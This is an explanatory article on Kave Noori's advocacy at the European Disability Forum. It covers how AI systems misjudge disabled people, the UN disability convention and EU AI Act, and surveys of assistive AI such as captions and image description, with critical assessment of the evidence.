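# Kave Noori on AI, disability bias and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities

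## Kave Noori, the European Disability Forum and the disability convention

Kave Noori has been the artificial intelligence (AI) policy officer of the European Disability Forum (EDF), a Brussels umbrella body for organisations run by disabled people and their families, since January 2023. Noori's work covers the AI systems that employers, schools and public authorities use to judge people, and the AI tools that disabled people choose for themselves. Nearly all of it is based on two legal texts, the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD) and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly adopted the CRPD in 2006, and the EU is a party to it.

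According to the European Disability Forum's *Kave Noori's Biography*, Noori worked in disability rights advocacy, privacy law and IT support before joining EDF, and has a background in Swedish administrative law. Administrative law governs decisions by public bodies, such as the refusal of a benefit, and many of Noori's examples are decisions of that kind. Noori now sits on the EU's AI Act Advisory Forum, where outside organisations and experts advise on how to apply the law. Noori is also on a technical committee for accessible and equitable AI systems at Accessible Standards Canada, the federal body that develops accessibility standards.

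Noori also writes for the Swedish Data Protection Forum, an association for people who work with privacy law, and does so weekly according to *Kave Noori*, a speaker profile from CPDP, a European privacy and data protection conference. But Noori's argument about disability and AI has reached the public mainly through EDF.

### EDF and its AI project

The members of the European Disability Forum (EDF) are organisations that represent disabled people across Europe. In a list of priorities for Hungary's presidency of the EU Council, EDF (2024) claimed to represent the interests of more than 100 million Europeans with disabilities. That figure is roughly the number of disabled people in Europe, not a count of EDF's members.

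Noori's position is part of a five-year project that runs to the end of 2027. According to the European Disability Forum's *Disability Inclusive Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the project's staff lobby EU policymakers, help draft technical standards, teach EDF's member organisations about AI, and explain disabled people's needs to inventors, scientists and officials. The European AI & Society Fund, a philanthropic fund, pays for the project, and EDF thanks it in the guides and the briefing that Noori wrote.

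In 2023, the European AI & Society Fund also published *Interview with Kave Noori and Marine Uldry from the European Disability Forum*. Uldry was then EDF's human rights policy coordinator. Most of the answers are not attributed to either speaker, so it is safest to treat them as EDF's view. The two explained that EDF became more aware of the subject when the European Commission proposed a law on AI, and that it had also heard from other marginalised groups about discrimination by AI systems in social security and hiring. They called the fund's support "a gamechanger for our capacity". Many of EDF's member organisations had little time to spend on AI because they were struggling to secure shelter and social support for their members.

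According to the interview, about three days before the vote, EDF persuaded the members of the European Parliament in charge of the AI Act to add mandatory accessibility requirements for the most strictly regulated systems. Accessibility means that disabled people can use a product or service on an equal basis with others. The requirement survived the negotiations and is now Article 16(l) of the Act. This matters for reading Noori's later work on the Act, because Noori was writing as an employee of an organisation that had influenced its text.

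### The convention's account of disability

The CRPD treats disability as the result of how a person's impairment interacts with their environment, whereas an older view treats it as a medical fact about the person. Under Article 1, disabled people include those with long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments that, together with barriers in their surroundings, can prevent them from participating fully in society. For example, a blind applicant can fill in an online job form if it works with a screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud. If the form doesn't work with one, the applicant is shut out, even though their impairment is the same.

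This is why the convention is relevant to software. Its drafters finished in 2006 and did not write about machine learning, but an AI system that cannot process someone's speech, or that gives someone a lower score for moving differently, fits the description of a barrier. In the 2023 interview, EDF also used the word "barrier" for AI systems whose developers had not considered disabled people.

*Understanding EU policies for people with disabilities* (2021, updated November 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, notes that EU law has no other harmonised definition of disability. The EU and all its member states are parties to the convention. According to the briefing, 23.9% of people aged 16 and over in the EU reported in 2024 that health problems caused long-standing limits on their usual activities. The question behind this figure attributes the limits to the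 person's health, while Article 1 of the convention attributes them partly to the person's surroundings, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many people the convention protects.

Article 2 supplies two definitions on which much of Noori's legal argument turns.

Universal design means designing products, environments, programmes and services so that all people can use them, to the greatest extent possible, without adaptation or a special version. The drafters added that this does not rule out assistive devices for groups who need them. In *A disability-inclusive Artificial Intelligence Act*, a guide for disability organisations, Noori (2024) explains that under universal design, developers should think about accessibility from the beginning so that nobody has to adapt the product afterwards.

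Reasonable accommodation is a necessary and appropriate adjustment for one person in one situation. It lets a disabled person exercise their rights on an equal basis with others, and it must not impose a disproportionate or undue burden. Denying it counts as discrimination under the same article.

Suppose an employer uses an automated online test to sift job applicants. Universal design would mean building the test to work with a screen reader and a keyboard, and captioning every video, before anyone applies. Reasonable accommodation would mean giving an applicant who still cannot use the test extra time or a conversation with a human recruiter. An employer needs both because no designer can foresee every applicant's needs. Universal design is limited by the phrase "to the greatest extent possible" and reasonable accommodation by undue burden, so people can dispute what a given developer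 or employer must do.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every EU country without a national law to implement it. Noori (2025), in *A guide to monitor implementation in your country*, compares it to a product safety law. The Act limits how an organisation may use AI once another law allows the use, but it generally doesn't grant permission itself. For instance, police may use facial recognition only where national or EU law authorises it, and the AI Act then sets the outer limits.

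The Act bans a few practices, such as exploiting a person's disability to manipulate them in a way that causes significant harm. It permits but strictly regulates high-risk AI, which includes systems for hiring, school admission, loans and public benefits. For chatbots and deepfakes, the Act mostly requires disclosure, and it adds no duties for minor uses such as spam filters. General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have their own rules, and a system built on one can fall into any of these categories, depending on its use.

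The link to the convention is in recital 80, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. The recital cites the EU's obligations under the CRPD and refers to universal design.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus. Parliament adopted it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position*, a notice from the European Platform for Rehabilitation. The most important change here is a delay. Noori and colleagues explain in the European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) that, under the original Act, the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. The new date is December 2027. For AI inside products such as toys, vehicles and medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. If an employer uses an AI system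 to help reject an applicant today, the applicant therefore cannot yet rely on those duties.

### Noori's writing and talks

The earliest pieces are short web articles, the "AI and Disability Series" of 2023. In the first, published by the European Disability Forum in August, Noori explained to disabled readers that a chatbot finds statistical patterns in huge amounts of text and uses them to answer, without understanding any of it. Noori worried that members of marginalised groups might not dare to campaign on AI because they thought they needed a computer science degree first. By October, Noori had moved on to training, which the Forum's *Training an Artificial Intelligence* describes as translating the human world into numbers.

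These primers are imprecise in places. To show how a model picks up grammar, Noori wrote that it will learn from its data that an English sentence should not start with "but". A model would instead learn that sentences can start with "but", because many published ones do.

The guides to the AI Act are much longer. The first came out in October 2024 with an easy-to-read version, the European Disability Forum's *The risks of Artificial Intelligence for people with disabilities* (2024). The European Disability Forum's *How to advocate for disability-inclusive AI* reports that Noori said at the launch webinar that the guide was meant to explain the Act to disability advocates and show them how to press national authorities. The second edition followed on 27 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Disability Forum publishes new version of its guide to inclusive implementation* (2025).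 Noori had revised it to cover the Commission's new guidelines, including those on banned practices and the legal definition of an AI system. The European Disability Forum's webinar *The AI Act in 2026* was scheduled for November 2026 to introduce a third edition, with Noori due to speak on the guide and the AI Omnibus.

Noori prepared the June 2026 briefing on the Omnibus with help from Uldry and Alejandro Moledo, EDF's head of policy. The briefing states EDF's objections in the organisation's own name. It predates the Council's vote, so it describes the Omnibus as a deal still awaiting adoption.

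Noori has also given talks to EDF's members, two committees of the European Parliament, and a Nordic workshop on working life in September 2025. Apart from a set of slides from May 2025, these talks are available mainly through the organisers' summaries, so the wording may not be Noori's.

Nearly all of this is advocacy or teaching material. Noori does not measure how AI systems perform on disabled people, and the evidence in these works comes mostly from others. In a typical talk from November 2023, as the European Disability Forum reported it, Noori presented the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which the authorities used AI to detect fraud and falsely accused many families who were entitled to the money. Noori pointed listeners to a report by Amnesty International and to a panel of legal experts at the Council of Europe. The discrimination in that case was by nationality, but Noori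 argued that disabled people could suffer in similar ways. The analogy is sensible, since many disabled people also depend on benefits, but the Dutch case contains no finding about disabled claimants.

Noori's (2025) slides, *AI from the perspective of people with disabilities*, list eight risks in a line or two each, with no error rates or references. One risk is that software for detecting AI-written text has low accuracy. Noori doesn't give the accuracy or say whether it is lower for disabled writers, so readers have to get that information from whoever tested the software. In the first guide, Noori illustrates the ban on exploiting disabled people with three invented cases, labelled as theoretical.

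One documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure happens and to prompt a regulator to ask about it. It cannot show how common the failure is or whether a human official would have done better. Noori's material points to research on those questions but does not replace it.

The legal explanations are easier to check, and they contain slips. In the 2024 guide, Noori treated general-purpose AI as a separate risk level between high and low, but dropped this in the second edition. Noori's 2025 timeline gives August 2027 as the start of the high-risk duties, which was right for AI inside regulated products but a year late for hiring, education and benefits, the uses that matter most to disabled people. The 2026 briefing has the correct dates. These documents are the best source on what EDF wants and why, but the text of the Act should settle any doubt about what the law requires.

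Noori makes three recurring arguments in them. First, AI systems misjudge disabled people because their training data (the examples from which they learn statistical patterns) represents disabled people poorly, and the systems then tend to treat people who differ from the average as wrong or suspicious. Second, assistive AI, meaning any AI that helps a disabled person do something, brings real benefits only if it is accessible and affordable and its developers consult disabled people from the first idea onwards. Third, because the EU and its member states are bound by the CRPD, they should govern AI according to the convention's duties of accessibility, equality and participation, and a product safety law based on risk categories only partly meets those duties.

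## How AI systems misjudge disabled people

Disability bias means that an AI system treats disabled people systematically worse than others or judges them less accurately. Noori most often blames training data that includes too few disabled people, which explains some of the failures described in Noori's guides and talks. In other cases, the system could still misjudge people even if developers collected far more data, because those people differ from nearly everyone else in the data or because the system relies on a trait that happens to accompany a disability.

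### Missing data

In the 2023 article on training for the European Disability Forum, Noori argued that if developers don't choose examples that reflect human diversity, the resulting numbers describe people inaccurately and the system gives bad answers. Noori concluded that "humans are most likely at fault – not the technology", because people choose the data, decide how much to test, and judge whether a system suits a task.

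This is a sensible claim about responsibility, but it doesn't fully explain the errors. Noori partly admitted this in the same article, adding that people are sometimes too complex to represent in an equation. If so, a careful team could choose its data well and still build a system that misjudges some people. The team would then be at fault for using the system for decisions it couldn't handle.

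Some failures seem to come from missing examples. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, point to software that identifies people by their typing rhythm, which may not work for someone born with fewer fingers. Noori (2025) describes a test of facial recognition on people with Down's syndrome by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. The software's age estimates ranged from 16 years too young to 23 years too old. According to the European Disability Forum's *Access to services*, Eticas's chief executive, Gemma Galdon Clavell, said that a Swiss insurance company used the system and that it mistook some people for children under five. An adult misjudged in this way could lose access to a service. Noori gives no error range for people without Down's syndrome, so it is unclear how much worse the software performs on people who have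 it.

Developers of automated vehicles still lack varied data on wheelchairs. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) note that existing datasets record only whether a wheelchair is present. They collected 467 test images with labels for chair type, lighting and anything blocking the view. Image models did well on clean pictures and worse on badly blurred ones.

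Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024) worked on a related gap in pose estimation, where software locates a person's limbs in an image. For *WheelPose*, they animated wheelchair users in a game engine, had human evaluators check the movements, and turned the results into training images. This is reasonable when the only problem is a shortage of examples. Noori has called for varied, disability-inclusive datasets since the first article in the 2023 series, the European Disability Forum's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, and conceded there that they can be "a great challenge" to achieve.

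### Distance from the average

More training data does not always correct an AI system's mistakes about disabled people. In *We Count*, a talk for the web standards body W3C, Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, described testing models that guide automated vehicles through intersections in 2015. The test case was a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards, effectively but erratically. In the simulation, every model drove on and hit her. The developers asked Treviranus to come back once they had trained the models on more data about people in wheelchairs at intersections. On the retest, the models hit her again, with greater confidence. Treviranus explained that the models had learned from the extra data to expect wheelchair users to travel forwards.

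Noori and Uldry retold this in their interview with the European AI & Society Fund, but described the extra data as "more traffic situations". According to Treviranus, the developers had already added wheelchair users to the data, and the retelling leaves out this most important detail. If they had added only ordinary traffic, the obvious answer would be to add wheelchair users.

For example, suppose that 990 of 1,000 clips of wheelchair users crossing a road show them moving forwards. A model trained on the clips will put the chance of forward movement at about 99%. With 10,000 clips in the same proportions, the estimate is still about 99%, but its margin of error shrinks to about a third of its previous size. The extra clips strengthen the evidence for a rule that is wrong about Treviranus's friend, even though the data represents people like her in exact proportion to their numbers.

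So adding more data of the usual kind can fail, and so can using proportional data. Developers could deliberately over-represent rare cases, for example by animating wheelchair users who move backwards, but they can only add cases that somebody has thought of, and the next person may be unusual in some other way. They could also make the car stop for anything in its path, regardless of which way it predicts the person or object will move.

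The story is weak evidence. Treviranus doesn't name the models or give confidence scores, and the test is more than ten years old. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, by the US disability rights group DREDF, cites it as "anecdotal evidence". The reasoning behind the story has some support elsewhere. *Outlier bias*, a conference abstract on software that classifies kerb ramps, distinguishes the systematic errors that most critics of AI discuss from errors that arise because AI handles exceptions badly.

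At a workshop in October 2023, Treviranus told members of the European Disability Forum that statistical AI is extremely accurate for people near the average and gets worse the further someone is from it. The organisers summarised the workshop in the Forum's *Artificial Intelligence, inclusive education and employment*. Treviranus later chaired the Canadian standards committee on which Noori sits. The committee's standard, Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), uses the term "statistical discrimination" for the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average, and states that proportional representation in the data cannot fix it. The committee formally approved that text, which goes further than Noori's 2023 articles.

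Treviranus has tried a remedy called the "lawnmower of justice". It cuts off the top of the bell curve, so that a model learns less from typical people and more from those at the edges. Treviranus called it a very early model and gave no figures for its accuracy. Discarding information about the most common cases could make predictions worse for the majority, and a developer would need to know by how much.

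Bias tests have the same problem. They usually compare one defined group with another, but Treviranus argues that the only thing disabled people share in the data is their distance from the average.

### Proxies

A proxy is a measured trait that correlates with disability even though nobody has recorded the disability itself. Binns and Kirkham give the example of some lenders' models, which link correct capitalisation in loan applications to creditworthiness. Capitalisation may be unrelated to whether people with dyslexia repay loans, but the model would still give them lower scores for mistakes. Deleting every record of dyslexia wouldn't help, because the model never used one. Adding more borrowers with dyslexia to the training data may not help much either if the model cannot distinguish them from careless applicants.

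Binns and Kirkham wrote only that people with dyslexia "might be unfairly downgraded". Noori cites them under the heading "Evidence of problems" and writes that banks disadvantage people with dyslexia in this way, which presents a plausible risk as a finding. The claims about an AI tool for child welfare agencies also became more certain. In 2023, in the first article for the European Disability Forum, Noori wrote that the tool was under scrutiny for "possibly" discriminating against disabled parents, and that activists could not be sure because the algorithm and data were secret. The 2025 guide describes algorithms as "disproportionately flagging parents with disabilities", but its source is a news article whose headline states only that a tool "may" flag them.

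Newer evidence suggests that screening software reacts to surface features. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented job candidates at fixed levels of competence and gave each one several résumés that differed in wording, structure and polish but contained the same evidence of qualifications. Across six set-ups of open language models, those that were good at picking out the stronger candidates did not always make stable decisions when only the presentation changed. Chen and Xiao did not test disabled applicants, but people with dyslexia are among those most likely to lose out.

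Other proxies are physical. In the 2025 slides, Noori claims that anti-cheating software for home exams flags behaviour common among disabled people. A student with a tic, for instance, might keep turning away from the screen. The guide cites the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, on this point but gives no rate of false accusations.

Extra time would not protect that student or help a job applicant whose face the software scores. Binns and Kirkham cite HireVue, a hiring software company that once claimed facial actions could account for 29% of a candidate's employability score. HireVue dropped facial analysis after an outside audit.

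Noori's slides also list, without a source, emotion recognition software that classifies sign language grammar as aggression. In the interview with the European AI & Society Fund, Noori and Uldry explained that a signer can turn a statement into a question by lowering the eyebrows, tilting the head and leaning forward. Software trained on hearing people could classify those movements as anger. Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, a law and technology professor at Leiden University, told the October 2023 workshop that many datasets in this field leave out people with particular health conditions.

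*Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025), a review of 76 publications, cites a content moderation case from one of them. A Deaf livestreamer said she was immediately banned for showing a middle finger when she had been signing the words "middle finger".

### Fraud detection and the Dutch comparison

Systems that look for benefit fraud often treat anomalies as grounds for suspicion. Noori argues that disabled people "stand out in statistics" and therefore face more frequent scrutiny.

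According to the European Disability Forum's summary of Noori's talk, families falsely accused in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal faced financial ruin and lost jobs or custody of their children, and some people killed themselves. The scandal centred on nationality rather than disability, but a false accusation could have equally severe consequences for a disabled claimant.

Discrimination by an AI system is harder to detect when it is based on disability than when it is based on nationality. Nationality is a single entry in a record, so an investigator can compare how often the system flags citizens and foreigners. Disability takes many forms, and an agency may not have recorded it.

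The 2025 guide describes a court case brought by fourteen organisations in France, including the disability organisation APF France handicap, over an algorithm that the national family benefits fund uses to score claimants for risk. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained parts of the algorithm. By Noori's account, their analysis suggests that having a disability may alone push someone over the threshold for investigation. The system counts the disability directly rather than through a proxy.

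Amnesty International reported that Danish authorities use up to 60 models to detect fraud. After gaining partial access to four of them, it warned of a risk of discrimination against disabled people. In Serbia, Amnesty found that people lost social assistance because a central registry held wrong information about them, a much simpler failure than model bias. The French case supports Noori's argument better than the Dutch one.

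### The hate-speech example

To show how a rule that treats everyone alike can produce bias, Noori imagines a filter that deletes any sentence scoring below -0.30 on a scale from negative to positive. The scores come from Venkit and Wilson's *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities* (2021). The last column, added here for comparison, uses a stricter cut-off.

| "My neighbour is a ... person" | Score | Cut-off -0.30 | Cut-off -0.05 |
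| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| beautiful | 0.85 | passes | passes |
| tall | 0.00 | passes | passes |
| mentally handicapped | -0.10 | passes | blocked |
| black | -0.16 | passes | blocked |
| blind | -0.50 | blocked | blocked |

With Noori's cut-off, the filter blocks "blind", an ordinary word that blind people use about themselves, but lets through the more offensive "mentally handicapped". Changing the cut-off doesn't solve this, because "blind" and "black" score as more offensive than "mentally handicapped", so any filter strict enough to block that phrase also blocks both words.

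Noori copied the scores correctly, but they come from TextBlob, a programming library that rates how positive or negative a text is, not from a hate-speech filter. Noori added the cut-off as an illustration.

Venkit and Wilson also ran a larger test, closer to real moderation. They took sentences about disability from Reddit and Twitter, swapped in words for different groups, and scored the results with several tools, including a classifier trained to detect toxic comments. The classifier's average toxicity score for the Twitter sentences was 0.30 with words such as "deaf", "blind" and "mentally handicapped", and 0.09 with words such as "tall". Clinical terms such as "hearing loss" averaged 0.13, the same as words for non-disabled people.

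So this classifier reacted more to vocabulary than to the subject of disability. Part of the 0.30 may be justified, since "handicapped" offends many people, but the list also contains neutral words. In *Automated Ableism* (2023), Venkit, Srinath and Wilson again found significant bias in every sentiment and toxicity tool they tested.

### Tests of newer language models

*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) tested four large language models on ableist remarks about autistic people, meaning remarks that express prejudice against them as disabled people. The models recognised language about autism but often missed what made a remark offensive. Although they can take a whole sentence into account, they tended to match keywords. Human annotators considered the context, the speaker and the likely effect.

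*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of hiring. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. The prompts varied the candidate's disability (blindness, cerebral palsy or autism), gender, nationality and caste, but kept age and experience the same. The researchers used a language model, which they had checked against expert labels, to look for eight kinds of harm, such as doubting a candidate's independence or valuing the person as a token of diversity.

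Researchers found at least one harm in 99.7% of the conversations they examined about disabled candidates. Disabled candidates experienced up to 58 times as much harm as candidates with no stated identity. Two widely used safety tools, Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, flagged nothing.

The baseline for the 58-fold figure was bound to be low, because five of the eight harms are specific to disability and a candidate with no stated disability could hardly suffer them. The definitions of harm are also broad. One example is the remark "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else", which some readers would take as support. Phutane and colleagues measured what the models wrote about candidates, not how many they rejected. Still, in one model's output, a manager asked whether a candidate's disability would "hinder" working with other teachers, and a real recruiter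 who read that might well be influenced by it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The study compared GPT-4o's comments on ableist language with comments by trained members of the disability community. Disabled participants agreed with both equally and preferred the AI's, mainly for their consistency and accessible style, though they valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human comments. The result may differ from that of Phutane and colleagues because they asked models to discuss a job applicant, while Smith and colleagues asked the model to deal with ableist language. A model may explain prejudice well when someone asks about it and still reproduce it in other work.

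### Uses that are wrong even when accurate

Noori also argues that some uses of AI are wrong even if developers remove the bias and the system judges a disabled person accurately. Wang and colleagues describe scholars who similarly hold that some systems may be unethical "whether or not they are fair".

Noori's guide illustrates the idea with a Danish example that involves no software. A woman told Amnesty International that a social worker had stayed in her home, even while she showered, to time exactly how much help she needed. The timing may have been accurate, but having someone there to do it humiliated her.

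Noori's main case is from the UK, where police passed videos of disabled protesters to the authorities that decide on disability benefits. According to the European Disability Forum, Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, gave a fuller account at the November 2023 workshop. Police in Manchester filmed an environmental demonstration and said the cameras were there to keep order. It later emerged that they had used facial recognition and shared the footage with the Department for Work and Pensions, which matched it with a list of people on disability benefits. Some protesters lost their benefits and faced fraud charges.

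Noori mentions facial recognition in a heading, but the text below it refers to surveillance "with or without AI", and the news headlines in the footnotes are about police sharing footage and information. The evidence for the sharing is therefore stronger than the evidence for AI's role in it.

Even if the software had identified every protester correctly, officials could still have misjudged them, because a few minutes of video cannot show what someone is able to do on most days. A person might manage a march and then spend two days in bed. To that extent, the objection is still about accuracy.

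Even if officials took benefits only from people who had claimed too much, the matching would still affect honest claimants. A disabled person on benefits would risk an investigation by going to a protest, while a non-disabled person would not, and Noori warns of a "chilling effect" on disabled people's freedom of speech. Officials could argue that the public has an interest in stopping fraud, and Noori accepts that the AI Act allows AI for that purpose. But the matching may also be unlawful. Binns and Kirkham explain that data protection law bars organisations from reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose, and the police said they had filmed to keep order. The law has exceptions, particularly for crime, and an investigator who already has good reason to suspect one person may be entitled to look at a video of them.

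Checking a whole crowd against a list of benefit claimants is much harder to defend. Noori's claim holds here, and more reliable face recognition would make things worse by giving disabled people more reason to stay at home.

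## When assistive AI helps and when it fails

Noori is more hopeful about AI that disabled people use themselves than about AI that others use to judge them. In their interview with the European AI & Society Fund, Noori and Uldry gave the example of a voice-controlled assistant that operates the lights, the television or the washing machine. They also described a journalist with limited mobility who can write articles thanks to dictation software.

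*Translating Life into Numbers*, Noori's September 2023 article for the European Disability Forum, mentions software that summarises meetings and draws up to-do lists, which could help people who are hard of hearing or have a cognitive disability. It also mentions medicine reminders and Be My Eyes, an app that describes a blind person's surroundings aloud. Noori's 2025 slides add a planning assistant for people with Alzheimer's disease, autism or ADHD, and textbooks that adapt to how a child learns. The benefit of these textbooks is less certain than the others, because Noori doesn't name a school that has tried one and the slides also list "reduced quality of education" as a risk of AI.

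Some of these tools are designed for disabled people, while others are mass-market products that happen to help them. Noori and Uldry count both as useful. Some tools combine the two. According to Noori's 2025 guide, the app Be My AI uses GPT-4, a general-purpose model, to describe images to blind people. The app's designers can build it around blind users, but they depend on another company for the accuracy of the descriptions.

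### A survey of AI users

The American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit, has published independent evidence on several of these tools. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,070 disabled and 665 non-disabled adults between July and October 2025. More than 15 disability organisations helped develop the questions, and people could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language.

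Everyone in the survey already used AI at least occasionally, and "AI" included older tools such as Siri and automatic captions. About 72% had at least a bachelor's degree, and only nine people reported an intellectual disability. In a 2024 UK survey by Euan's Guide, a disability access charity, 63% of disabled people knew nothing about AI or had only heard of it in passing. The American figures therefore describe fairly experienced users and leave out people who tried AI and gave up.

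Blind and low-vision people used voice assistants for more purposes than sighted people did. For example, 82% of blind and low-vision users dictated messages, compared with 54% of sighted users. But disabled people were no more likely than others to control appliances by voice, which was Noori and Uldry's first example. The survey measured how many people used a feature, not how much they needed it, so voice control could still help someone who cannot reach the switch more than it helps others.

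Note-taking software has become common since Noori wrote about it in 2023. In the survey, 58% of disabled people and 64% of non-disabled people used AI for notes or writing. One disabled student used it to break assignments into small steps and valued having a tutor that never became impatient. This use is similar to the planning assistant on Noori's slides.

### Consultation and the sign language glove

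Of the conditions that Noori and Uldry attach to these benefits, they illustrate early consultation most fully.

Noori and Uldry's example of what happens without it is the sign language glove, which reads the shape and position of a signer's hand and turns them into text or synthetic speech. Several inventors independently spent years on such gloves and won innovation prizes. Noori and Uldry say the gloves are useless to deaf people because about 70% of a signed message is in the facial expression and the tilt of the neck and upper body.

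Noori and Uldry give no source for the 70%, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. Sign linguists treat the face, head and body as essential to grammar, but the hands carry most of the vocabulary, and there is no common unit for measuring both. The eyebrow movement that marks a question also varies between sign languages. Noori and Uldry describe it as lowered eyebrows, but users of American Sign Language normally raise theirs for a yes-or-no question.

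The objection holds without the figure. If only the signer's face distinguishes "You are hungry" from "Are you hungry?", a glove will confuse the two however accurately it tracks the hand. The glove also translates in only one direction, so a hearing doctor might get a rough version of what the patient signed, but the patient would get no translation of the doctor's reply. A camera that also recorded the face could solve the first problem but not the second. Deaf people could have told the inventors about both problems before they built anything.

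A 2023 OECD study, based on interviews with more than 70 people about AI and disabled workers, gives broader support for early consultation. According to the European Disability Forum's *OECD report on Artificial Intelligence and Employment of People with Disabilities*, the obstacle interviewees cited most often was that developers did not involve disabled people, so their products did not meet real needs or did not fit with existing support. Noori, who contributed to the study for the Forum, asked developers to involve people with all types of disability.

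These are informed opinions, not a comparison of products made with and without consultation. The interviewees also cited other obstacles, including a lack of funding and new tools that did not work with people's existing devices. Early consultation can't be necessary for a tool to help, because Noori and Uldry accept that products aimed at everyone can be particularly useful to disabled people. Consultation matters most for a specialised device like the glove, which has little value if its intended users don't want it.

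### Accessibility, usability and cost

Noori's main example of an inaccessible tool is a chatbot for 1177, Sweden's health advice service, which patients could use instead of phoning a nurse. Noori's guide cites a 2023 evaluation in which researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm found that people with various disabilities could not use the chatbot. Noori concludes that the service introduced it too early and warns that patients who rely on it entirely might not get the right care in time.

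The evaluation supports the complaint about access, but Noori doesn't report any harm to patients. It is unclear whether the service, 1177 Direkt, has fixed the problems. Jönköping University's *Digital healthcare places high demands on both patients and staff* (2025) describes a later study of patients in general, who liked the service's accessibility but often did not know when medical staff were online or when to expect an answer. Computer Weekly reported on another Swedish survey, in which elderly and disabled people were the most likely to have been put off making doctors' appointments by poor-quality apps. The general complaint therefore still holds in Sweden, even if 1177 has improved.

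The same guide calls it regrettable that the AI Act's accessibility rules do not cover many of the tools disabled people choose for themselves, including image describers and voice-controlled devices. Other EU accessibility laws cover some of these tools.

Noori gives no detailed example of the affordability problem, but the American survey does. Of the 165 people who had ridden in a self-driving vehicle, only 36% said they could afford to ride in one whenever they wanted or needed to. The figure did not depend on disability, though a blind person who cannot drive has fewer alternatives. Of the 35 blind and low-vision riders, some had trouble finding the car, and only 49% called the ride fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. One power wheelchair user said that most self-driving cars were not designed for someone to get in and out alone.

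### Speech recognition

Noori's slides list speech-to-text as both an opportunity and a risk. It can help a hard-of-hearing person follow a hearing speaker when no interpreter is available, but in a conversation it also has to recognise the hard-of-hearing person's own speech, and it may fail to do so.

Users' reports support Noori on both points. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analyse the same American survey in more detail. Of the 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing people who used AI captions, 54% used them at least once a day. But 64% of all caption users thought human captions were better, and only 14% preferred AI captions.

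One person used captions for video calls with a nearly deaf grandmother, but the software often failed to recognise what she said. The grandchild thought her age or southern accent might be the reason. Another person called AI captions "horrible" at transcribing some devices that speak for people who cannot. Silverman and colleagues also found that voice assistants repeatedly misunderstood deaf people and people with speech disabilities. Someone with a stutter said the system treats a long pause as the end of a command.

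So this complaint still held in 2025, although the survey cannot show how often the software fails. Engineers usually measure this failure rate with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. To test Noori's claim, they would compare the word error rates for deaf and hearing speakers on the same sentences.

Captions with a low error rate can still contain a serious mistake. If captions turn "the surgery is not on Monday" into "the surgery is on Monday", only one word in six is wrong, but the meaning is reversed. One person in the survey wrote that "one skipped word almost killed my dog".

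### Image description and hidden mistakes

In September 2023, Noori wrote that detailed audio descriptions of the world could "happen soon". By 2025, 79% of the blind and low-vision people in the American survey were using AI to describe images or read text aloud, and about half of them did so every day. Nearly all used it to read text, and 76% used it to find out details such as what was in a can. Among all users of image description, 65% thought it was mostly or extremely accurate.

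The survey also asked whether the AI had ever made a mistake that hurt people or made their lives harder. The percentages below are calculated from Hanuschock and Silverman's counts, and two differ slightly from the ones they printed. For example, they give 15% for hearing disabled people, but 57 out of 473 is 12%.

| Tool | Users | Reported a harmful mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image description | Blind or low-vision | 61 of 290 (21%) |
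| Image description | Sighted, with another disability | 14 of 168 (8%) |
| Image description | Non-disabled | 15 of 164 (9%) |
| Captions | Deaf or hard of hearing | 13 of 54 (24%) |
| Captions | Hearing, with another disability | 57 of 473 (12%) |
| Captions | Non-disabled | 14 of 315 (4%) |

These figures can't be read as error rates, because blind people used image description far more often than sighted people, only 9% of whom used it daily, and so had more chances to encounter a mistake. Blind people also used it for riskier tasks, such as reading medical or financial information, and could not check the result by looking.

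One person asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medication, and it answered, "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The mistake was obvious because the tube contained no tablets. If the tool had misread how often to apply the cream, the person might never have noticed.

Disabled people rated image descriptions as more accurate, and captions as less accurate, than non-disabled people did. Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people notice mistakes in captions more easily than mistakes in descriptions. This is plausible, since a hard-of-hearing person may catch part of what someone says. Blind people may also rate descriptions highly because they mostly use the software to read text, which it may do better than describing a scene. If Silverman and colleagues are right, satisfaction surveys will tend to overstate how well image description works for the people who depend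 on it most.

### When an institution penalises the aid

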